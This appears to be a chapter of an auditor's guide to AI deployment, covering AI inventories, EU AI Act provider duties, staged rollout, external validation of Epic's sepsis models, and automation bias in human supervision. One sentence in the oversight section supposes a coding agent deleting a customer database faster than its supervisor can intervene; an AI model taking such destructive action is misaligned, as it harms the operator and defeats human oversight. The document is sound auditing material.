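Public bodies often have to list the AI systems they use. An auditor can compare the lists from different years to find systems whose stated purpose has expanded, or that have moved from trial to full use. The comparison only works if the lists are complete.

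California's agencies report each year on their use of high-risk automated decision systems. According to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026), they reported six systems in 2026 and none a year earlier, and the six include systems they had failed to report the previous year. At least part of the increase therefore came from better reporting, so an auditor needs each system's start date before treating a longer list as evidence of expansion.

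The US Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory of its AI uses for 2021 to 2024, although federal law required one, according to Hansen, who covered a GAO review for the government technology site MeriTalk. Officials had believed they had nothing to report, but at least one reportable system was in use. In 2024 the agency compiled an internal list but did not release it. Officials could not fully explain why, and cited poor documentation and staff turnover. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses that it described as far from full implementation.

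GAO traced the problem partly to a lack of written procedures, and the SBA agreed to establish some. Officials had sincerely thought the correct number was zero, so auditors should check a report of zero against software purchases, permissions and network traffic, as they would any other entry. Later lists also cannot fill in the missing years, so they cannot be used to date when a system's role grew.

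### Legal triggers in the EU AI Act

Expanding a system's use usually has no legal consequences of its own, but under the EU's AI Act some changes of use turn a customer into a provider, with all of a provider's duties. The Act's high-risk rules for hiring, the example used below, apply from December 2027.

Under the Act, a system's *intended purpose* is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A *substantial modification* is a change after the system enters the market that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

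Under *Article 25*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The last rule expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

For example, an employer might subscribe to a chatbot sold for drafting and summarising text. Its recruitment team writes standing instructions for ranking applicants, connects the chatbot to the application database and interviews only the top 20. Screening applicants is a high-risk use, and the supplier never offered the chatbot for it. Because the employer has changed the chatbot's intended purpose, it becomes the provider and needs a risk management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a monitoring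 plan, which few recruitment teams could produce.

Small changes to the story give a different answer.

| What happened | Provider of the hiring system |
|---|---|
| The supplier advertises the chatbot for ranking applicants | The supplier, because screening was part of the intended purpose from the start |
| The employer sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants | The employer |
| A software company builds a screening product on the chatbot and sells it under its own name | The software company |
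| The employer puts its own name on a high-risk screening product that it bought | The employer, though a contract can divide the duties differently |

When the employer takes over as provider, the chatbot's supplier is no longer the provider of that system but must still help. As amended in 2026, Article 25 requires the supplier to share sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not change the system into a high-risk one, so many suppliers have a reason to say this in their terms. An employer that ignores the restriction would have all the duties of a provider but no right under that provision to the information it needs to fulfil them. An auditor should therefore read the supplier's terms before asking for the employer's conformity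 assessment.

The case is less clear when one recruiter pastes a few CVs into the chatbot without permission. The employer has not formally adopted a new purpose, and it is debatable whether unapproved use "modifies" the intended purpose. Formal procedures are easier to classify than habits, so the auditor should look for standing instructions, a database connection or a manager's approval. Any of these makes it hard for the employer to deny that it has changed the purpose.

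The European Commission has clarified only part of this. On 19 May 2026 it published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding but will influence regulators, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft covers linked and agentic systems whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. An employer probably can't avoid the rules by having one agent summarise CVs, another score the summaries and a third write the rejections. Separate guidelines on substantial modification and on the responsibilities of suppliers and customers were still in preparation in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

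These triggers leave out much of what an auditor looks for. An employer that starts using a high-risk product to screen 100,000 applicants instead of 100 has normally not changed the product's purpose. If the employer also stops having a person review rejections, that could be a substantial modification, because human oversight is one of the Act's requirements. But the employer could reply that it changed its staffing, not the system. Until the Commission's guidelines settle the point, an auditor can make a stronger case by citing the provider's instructions for use, if they call for human review.

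### Conditions for expansion and staged rollout

In Practice 4.5, GAO recommends setting the conditions for expansion in advance, and an operator may conclude that the system's use should not expand. GAO also has auditors ask how the operator used its evaluations in the decision, because a favourable report gives little support to an expansion if nobody read it beforehand.

Useful conditions for expansion include numerical thresholds. The hospital could require that, before the model goes live on a new ward, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity there is at least 70%. If the model detects 80% of deteriorating patients, the margin of error has to be 10 percentage points or less, which requires data on about 62 deteriorating patients. The hospital would therefore need records for about 620 patients on a ward where 10% deteriorate, and about 3,100 in the maternity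 unit, where 2% do. The conditions should also name the person who approves the expansion, the staff available to respond, and the results that would lead the hospital to reverse it.

A serious objection to controlling new uses is that much of the value of AI, especially chatbots, comes from uses that nobody listed beforehand. GAO's Taka Ariga told AFCEA that AI projects often begin as prototypes and spread if they succeed, and that the ability to scale them is essential. Rules can delay this for a long time. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved a filing that Waymo had first submitted in January, under criteria for charging passengers that the regulator had set years earlier. Waymo argues on its safety pages that waiting leads to more deaths, citing simulations by the research organisation RAND in which earlier deployment of driverless cars prevented more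 injuries. Staff who find the approval process too slow may also use the system without telling anyone, which leaves an auditor worse off than before.

It helps to match the effort of approving new uses to their risk. An operator can approve whole classes of harmless use in advance, such as translating menus or drafting internal emails, and require individual approval for uses that affect someone's health, liberty, job or money.

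For riskier uses, a *staged rollout* lets the operator expand while it gathers evidence. The hospital could begin by running the model on the new ward without showing anyone the scores. This also prevents treatment prompted by the model from distorting the outcomes. If the results meet the conditions, nurses on one shift start to receive alerts, with a doctor reviewing each one, and the hospital extends the service only after checking response times and missed cases. It can return to the previous stage at any point. California's rules for driverless cars are similar. Manufacturers test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy, with at least 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for light vehicles, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

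Stages help only if they are long enough to expose the failures that matter. By the formula above, 50,000 miles without an injury crash rules out only rates above about 60 per million miles, some 15 times the human rate on Waymo's streets. A minimum like that can catch frequent mistakes but not rare ones, so the operator has to seek out difficult conditions, such as construction zones at night. The argument that delay leads to deaths also depends on the system being safer in its new use, which is what the stages are meant to test. Waymo's record on city streets supports faster expansion to similar streets much more than to freeways.

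The DMV has in effect sent Waymo back a stage. The company can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter, but it must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before driverless rides resume. News reports of the order give no figure for what would be sufficient. An auditor would want the DMV and Waymo to agree on one before the new test results come in.

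## Moving a system to a new setting

When use widens inside one organisation, the software, the records and many of the staff stay the same. *Porting* a system (moving it to another site or application) can change all of them at once. The buyer usually gets test results from somewhere else, and an auditor has to judge how well those results apply to the new site.

### The portability trap

Programmers learn to write code that works anywhere. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this habit leads to a *portability trap*, in which people reuse a solution designed for one social context in another, where it may mislead them or do harm. The mistake is easy to make in machine learning because very different problems look alike in code. The same classification program can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work,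 but moving it to a new setting doesn't bring along the courts, banks or managers that made its answers useful.

A tool that scores defendants before trial can have different effects in two counties if judges respond to it differently. Suppose it recommends detaining 30% of defendants in one group and 25% in another. In the county that tested the tool, judges follow every recommendation, so the gap between the groups is 5 percentage points. In a second county, the scores are the same, but judges follow all the recommendations to detain people in the first group and only 60% of those in the second. They detain 30% and 15%, which triples the gap to 15 points. Selbst and colleagues report that real judges follow such scores inconsistently, so a fairness guarantee that assumes they comply may not hold. They add that even two court jurisdictions can have such different concerns about fairness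 that a system doesn't transfer well between them.

People also move measures from one setting to another. Under a guideline in US employment law, a hiring test looks suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. This is only the first step in a legal procedure. The employer can reply that the test is job-related, and the person suing can then try to show that a less discriminatory test would work as well. Software that only checks for 80% leaves out the rest of this procedure. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) discusses this loss of context and mentions the portability trap among related risks.

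PredPol, a US company, sold police forces software that forecast crime using a model adapted from earthquake aftershocks. The analogy partly holds, because one burglary is often followed by others nearby. But seismometers record tremors without anyone looking for them, whereas police record some crimes only if an officer sees them. Suppose a force used such a model for drug offences in two districts that each had 100 offences a month, and police recorded 10 in each. If the force follows the forecast, sends extra patrols to one district and records 20 offences there, that district will appear to have twice as much drug crime as the other, and the next forecast will lead the force to send even more patrols there. This is less of a problem for burglary forecasts, because victims report burglaries wherever the patrols are.

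### Four things that change

Moving a system can change the population, the way staff record data, the meaning of the label and what people do with the output. The table gives examples for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| What changes | Example | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The new hospital treats more cancer patients | Ages, diagnoses and sepsis rates at both sites |
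| Recording | Blood test results reach the software an hour later | Units, missing values, delays and the source of each input |
| Label | One site identifies sepsis from bills, the other from test results | Written definitions, and a sample of cases that clinicians re-read |
| Use of the output | A nurse responds at once at one site, but alerts wait in a queue at the other | Who gets the alert, what they do and how soon |

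Differences in how sites record data are easy to miss because the software still runs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US hospital group Mass General Brigham installed a sepsis model from the software company Epic. Staff matched each input to its local equivalent and treated a blank oxygen field as meaning that the patient was breathing room air. At a hospital where a blank only means that nobody filled in the field, the same rule could make some very sick patients look healthy.

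Changing how an outcome is defined can change a model's measured performance, even if the model and patients stay the same. Dutta and colleagues tested a model on the same 198,494 hospital visits using three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. If two hospitals report different accuracy for the same model, an auditor should therefore compare their definitions before looking for a fault.

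A widely accepted definition can still be a poor training target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians, who read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition, a common training label. A model that alerts clinicians five hours before a patient meets that definition could therefore be too late to affect treatment.

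### When a result carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when researchers can apply the result of an experiment to a different population. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, then

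P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z), summed over age groups z

Here do(x) means giving everyone treatment x, y is the outcome, and the star marks New York. The formula takes the effects from Los Angeles and weights them by New York's ages. Importance weighting, described in the section on performance measures, applies the same idea to a model's accuracy:

expected accuracy at the new site = Σ (old accuracy in group z) × (new share of group z)

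Suppose a model is right for 90% of people under 65 and 70% of older people. At a site where 80% of people are under 65, its accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. At a site where only 30% are under 65, it should be 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76%. The 10-point drop is due entirely to the difference in age mix.

If measured accuracy at the new site is 68% instead, the age mix doesn't explain the other 8 points. The auditor should first check whether chance could. With 100 test cases the margin of error is about 9 points, so 68% would be compatible with 76%, but with 500 cases it is about 4 points and the shortfall is probably real. The auditor should then look at accuracy in each age group. If it is 82% for younger people and 62% for older people, both groups have lost 8 points, which suggests a difference in recording or labels. If younger people are still at 90%, older people must be at about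 59%, and the older people at the new site may differ from those in the original test, perhaps because many of them are over 85.

Reweighting depends on choosing the right groups, which can't be identified from the data alone. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this by replacing age with language skill, which doesn't affect how people respond to treatment but is correlated with age. If New Yorkers have different language skills because they are older, the result needs adjusting. If they are the same age and learned earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged and reweighting would introduce an error. Both explanations can fit the same records of skill, treatment and outcome, so choosing the groups requires knowing why the cities differ.

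Grouping patients by something that staff influence causes another problem. For example, if one hospital orders blood cultures (tests for infection in the blood) for nearly everyone with a fever and another orders them only for patients who look very ill, the tested patients at the two hospitals aren't comparable. It is safer to group patients by things settled before they arrived, such as age or a long-standing illness.

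Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers like to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They recommend drawing a causal diagram that marks every mechanism that might differ between the two populations, so that readers can see which mechanisms are assumed to be the same. An auditor can similarly ask the buyer for a plain-language list of what it assumes is the same at both sites, with the evidence for each assumption.

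### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells the record-keeping software that more than half of US hospitals use. Its original sepsis model, released in 2018, calculates a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

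In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. This was an *external validation*, a test on data from a site, period or population that the developer hadn't used. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

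Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because clinicians were already treating the patient. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient who might have been treated sooner as a result.

Much of the difference from Epic's figures comes from how sepsis was labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set its onset at the point when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had noticed, at about the time they noticed it. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that was less meaningful to hospitals and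 patients.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then tested how much the model relied on clinicians' suspicions. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital and removed scores from progressively earlier points in each patient's stay.

| Scores included | AUROC | Correct alerts | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
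| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalisations, so if 5% of the earliest alerts were correct, the model did no better than choosing patients at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

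The task is harder for any model early in a stay, when less data is available. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51) between the second and third tests, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. By this rough comparison, the harder task accounts for more than half of the fall in Epic's model, and its use of clinicians' orders as inputs probably accounts for much of the rest. Using those inputs also makes a model harder to move to another hospital, because hospitals differ in how soon they order tests.

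Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results from a study of nine other hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

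Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and got an average of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. A hospital that is thinking of buying the model could easily misread this interval, which describes the average over hospitals and not what any one hospital should expect. For a new hospital similar to the k already tested, an approximate 95% prediction interval is

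mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where s is the standard deviation of the results and t comes from a standard table. The nine hospitals have a mean of 0.65, s is 0.07 and t is 2.31, so a tenth hospital could expect an AUROC of anywhere from 0.49 to 0.82. The model might be useless there or fairly good, and only a local test would show which.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction tool, which uses a different type of model and can be trained on a hospital's own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits to four US health systems, all of which had tuned it to local data.

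| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues used only scores from before clinicians acted. Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were a reasonable guide this time.

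The cut-offs still varied widely. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught far fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37. A hospital that copies another's settings could therefore get poor results even if the model is good.

The last row of the table matters as much as the AUROC. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if a complete blood count isn't available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would reduce its sensitivity from 60% to 0.7 × 60% = 42%. At Emory, where 10% were left out, sensitivity would fall to 54%. The difference may come from how quickly each hospital's laboratory works, which testing the software alone would not show.

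The mix of patients probably explains part of the variation in AUROC. The median visit lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and about 22 hours at Michigan, and patients with minor problems, such as a sprained ankle, are easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. A hospital that plans to use the model only on its wards should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

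A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count its predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies evaluate one result per patient, such as the highest score during the stay, although staff see a series of scores. When Wong and colleagues evaluated every score separately over the whole stay, the AUROC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

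The alerts were live during the study, which may have made the model look better than it was. The researchers' definition counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompted both could help the case count as sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests this effect was small. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

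### Epic's deterioration score and COVID-19

In 2020 hospitals faced COVID-19, a disease that was not in any of their models' training data. Some used Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, on patients with the disease. Patel and colleagues list the results. At the University of Michigan, the AUROC was 0.80 for 607 patients with COVID-19, the same as for 21,740 patients without it. Another Michigan study of 392 patients with the disease found 0.79. But a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 500 patients found only 0.63, and the confidence intervals are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

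Patel and colleagues advise caution about the two Michigan results because both cover only COVID-19 patients. That caution is fair when estimating the score's general accuracy, but these are the relevant results for a hospital deciding whether to use the score on COVID-19 patients.

Even at Michigan, the same score indicated a different risk for COVID-19 patients, because 20.6% of them deteriorated compared with 4.2% of other patients. If the two groups differ only in prevalence, the odds formula from the section on performance measures multiplies the odds of deterioration by 5.9, so a score that indicates a 10% risk for other patients would indicate about a 40% risk for COVID-19 patients. The hospital could have kept the model but would have needed a new cut-off.

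Geographical distance is a poor guide to how well a model will transfer. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 for its model for predicting unplanned readmissions. The model scored 0.69 at a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, but 0.51, about the same as guessing, among 467 patients at Duke University who were receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital.

### Language models in a new language or profession

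An operator that moves a language model to another country has to separate the effect of the language from that of the local documents. Suppose the screening tool from earlier sections catches 92% of English documents that contain personal information, and a company wants to use it in Germany. The company has the English test documents professionally translated into German, and also collects and labels real German ones. If the tool catches 88% of the translated documents and 74% of the real ones, the language accounts for about 4 points of the drop. The other 14 come from differences in the documents or labels, such as unfamiliar formats for addresses and identity numbers, or a broader legal definition of personal information. The split is approximate because translators may tidy up awkward text, making it easier to process.

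When a system moves from one profession to another, the auditor can ask experts from both to grade the same answers. Suppose doctors accept 90% of a model's summaries of medical records and insurance lawyers accept 60% of the same summaries. The difference comes from what each profession needs. The lawyers may want exact dates that a doctor would leave out. Accuracy figures from the doctors would therefore be little help to a law firm, even if the instructions were translated or reworded.

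### A protocol for local validation

Local validation starts with *silent running*, the hidden first stage of the rollout described in the previous section. At Mass General Brigham, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes from March to August 2024, but clinicians did not see the results. A silent run uses data as they arrive, including any delays and gaps, unlike a test on old records. But if an older model is still sending alerts, its alerts still affect how clinicians treat patients.

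Before the run begins, staff check the inputs and the label. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen patient records to confirm that their software identified sepsis correctly. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits, so if they drew the records from all visits, only about one would have involved sepsis. Reviewing two separate samples would be better, such as 50 cases that the software labels as sepsis and 200 that it doesn't, with more of the second group taken from patients who had an infection.

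As with expansion to a new ward, the sample size depends mainly on the number of cases. One useful measure is the ratio of observed cases, O, to the number the model predicted, E. For a prevalence of π, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from O/E divided by f to O/E multiplied by f, where

f = e^(1.96 × √[(1 − π)/O])

*New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for general practice that researchers also tested on data from two Dutch hospitals. At one, 163 of 440 patients had sepsis, 1.4 times as many as a simplified version of the model predicted. Here f is 1.13, so the interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.6, and the simplified version clearly predicted too few cases. A hospital where 5% of patients have sepsis would need data on about 8,000 patients, including about 400 with sepsis, to measure the ratio to within about 10%.

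The hospital then repeats the analysis for important subgroups, such as wards, age groups and ethnic groups, and reports the number of cases in each. Subgroups with very few cases can produce misleadingly precise figures. Under one of the three sepsis definitions, only one patient among 1,397 obstetric admissions at Mass General Brigham had sepsis, and the AUROC for this group was 0.04, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.05. The interval is narrow because there were many patients without sepsis to compare her with, but one case provides almost no evidence of how the system would score other cases. An auditor should disregard an AUROC based on so few cases and read the case notes instead.

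If the model ranks patients well but predicts too many or too few cases, the hospital can recalibrate it. At the Dutch hospital, multiplying every patient's odds by about 1.6 would make the average prediction match the outcomes, so a predicted risk of 20% would become 29%. Recalibration needs far less data than retraining, but it doesn't improve the ranking, so it can't fix a model with an AUROC of 0.54. The hospital then checks the new probabilities and the cut-off on patients from later months.

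A *stopping rule*, which the hospital writes down before the run starts, prevents managers from extending a disappointing test until the results improve. Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 60% and plans to check the results after 100 and 200 sepsis cases. Because it checks twice, it uses a stricter 99% confidence interval for the first check. If the model has caught 45 of 100 cases, the interval is 32% to 58%, so the hospital rejects the model. If it has caught 66, the interval includes 60% and the run continues. After 200 cases, the hospital goes ahead only if the lower end of the 95% interval is above 60%, which requires at least 134 correct detections. The rule should also cap the number of alerts at what staff can handle.

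### Repeated validation and small sites

A successful local validation applies only to the site and period studied. Wong and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Ben Van Calster and others titled "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model". *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a life cycle in which researchers continue to study a medical AI system after launch, because clinical practice and patients change. Epic's sepsis models support this view, since their results varied between hospitals, definitions and versions, and no single study could have predicted them all.

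Small sites can't follow this advice in full. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study, which serve rural areas, had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. A hospital with half that number could measure the ratio of observed to predicted cases only to within about 30%. Narrowing that to within 10% would take nearly four years, and by then the hospital would probably have a new version of the model. Requiring every hospital to run a full validation would in practice limit such models to large hospitals, even where rural patients might benefit most.

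Hospitals can share much of the work of evaluating a system. Mass General Brigham ran one evaluation for nine hospitals, and a supplier with hundreds of customers could organise the same for groups of similar sites. A small hospital can then use its group's estimate of accuracy and spend its own time on checks that need little outcome data, such as whether inputs arrive on time and in the right units, and how many alerts staff receive. Singh has called for more regulatory oversight, and for open-source models that hospitals can easily test and switch off.

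As with Waymo's crash figures, pooled results can hide a failure at one site, so each hospital should still look at its own cases. Suppose ten small hospitals each have 40 sepsis cases, and the model catches 70% of them at nine hospitals but only 20% at the tenth, where a software fault delays the blood results. The pooled sensitivity is 65%, which looks acceptable. The tenth hospital's result, 8 out of 40, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 32%, far below 70%. Forty cases are enough to show that the model is failing at that hospital, though too few to detect a decline of a few points.

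## How well people supervise AI systems

When a software fault makes a hospital's model miss most sepsis cases, an attentive nurse might still notice the patients it missed. Many rules on AI rely on people to catch such errors. In experiments, people catch fewer errors than these rules assume, and the number depends heavily on how they work and what they can see.

### Three arrangements

Operators can give people three different roles.

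| Arrangement | Example | What it asks of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides each case (*human in the loop*) | A radiologist reads a mammogram with an AI suggestion on the screen | Enough time for each case, and information beyond the suggestion |
| A person watches and can step in (*human on the loop*) | An engineer watches a coding agent and can interrupt it | Alertness for hours, and enough warning to act before the harm |
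| No person can intervene in time (*human out of the loop*) | Software blocks a card payment in milliseconds | Nothing at that moment, so people have to set limits beforehand and correct mistakes afterwards |

A single system can combine different levels of human supervision. At CISA, analysts decide what happens to the records that the privacy tool sends them, while other records may pass without an analyst reviewing them.

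An operator can easily overrate the second arrangement. If an agent takes two seconds to delete a customer database and its supervisor needs ten seconds to understand what is on her screen, she is out of the loop for that action, because she can't prevent it however alert she is.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) also classifies supervision by when it happens. People can check that a system is sound before anyone uses it, or they can review its suggestions and hear appeals against its decisions. Where nobody can intervene in time, people can supervise the system only through the early checks and the appeals.

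### Why supervisors fail

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system hasn't flagged. Some people miss the signs of an error, while others assume the system is more likely to be right than they are. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

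Rare errors are harder to catch. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe puts the share of women with cancer in North American breast screening at about 0.4%, and notes that readers are more likely to miss a cancer as the disease becomes rarer. Even if an AI tool removed half of the scans as clearly normal, the share among the rest would only double to 0.8%. Reviewers are probably also more likely to miss an AI system's mistakes when those mistakes are rare. If a system is wrong once in 500 cases, a reviewer who checks 50 cases a day will see one error every two working weeks on average, and errors will appear less often as the system improves.

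Reviewers also need enough time, and they need information that doesn't come from the system. A reviewer with 400 cases and seven hours has 63 seconds for each, including opening the file. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check. Showing people the system's reasons doesn't reliably help, and can make them trust a wrong answer more.

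Supervisors may also lose the skill they need. A radiologist who always reads with AI gets little practice reading without it, and a trainee may never learn how. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna therefore wants young radiologists to be prepared with particular care, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Such a loss would take months or years, so an afternoon's experiment can't measure it.

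Supervisors can also do harm by overriding correct outputs. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she spoils. Then

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases, and the reviewer corrects 60% of those errors but introduces errors into 4% of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is 2% + 3.8% = 5.8%, slightly worse than without her. If drift then raises the system's error rate to 20%, the same reviewer, working at the same rates, reduces it to 11.2%. An operator who had removed her because she didn't improve the results before the drift would lose that reduction.

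Doctors in a 2024 trial made too little use of a language model's good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with the model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

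### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 deliberately wrong.

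| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. The drop is measured against results with correct suggestions, which may themselves have improved the ratings, so it doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and that the figures don't carry over directly to practice.

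Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided both problems. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same scans with a commercial AI tool. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed. Median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 to five or six.

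Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations a second on these cancers when readers used AI, compared with 0.47 without it. This drop is small relative to the fall in detection, so readers probably looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them. Readers did better with AI on 14 healthy scans that the tool had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. The tool shows a suspicion score with each mark, so a low score may have reassured them.

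The study was small, and because everyone read without AI first, anything else that changed in the six weeks could have affected the results. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers also had little experience working with AI.

Other studies found that AI helps radiologists. In an eye-tracking study in *Radiology*, which the Radiological Society of North America reported in 2025, 12 radiologists read scans from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, they were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at areas with real lesions. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane reports that in another study in the same journal, AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of specialists.

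These findings are compatible, because results can improve on average while getting worse in the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose an AI tool misses 100 of 1,000 cancers. Readers who rely on it find 32 fewer of those 100, as in the eye-tracking study. If its marks raise their detection of the other 900 by 6 percentage points, they find 54 more, so the tool helps overall. Now suppose a software update makes the tool miss 250. At the same rates, readers find 80 fewer of those 250 and 45 more of the other 750, so the tool does net harm. The readers are the ones who should notice this, but relying on the tool has led them to look less closely.

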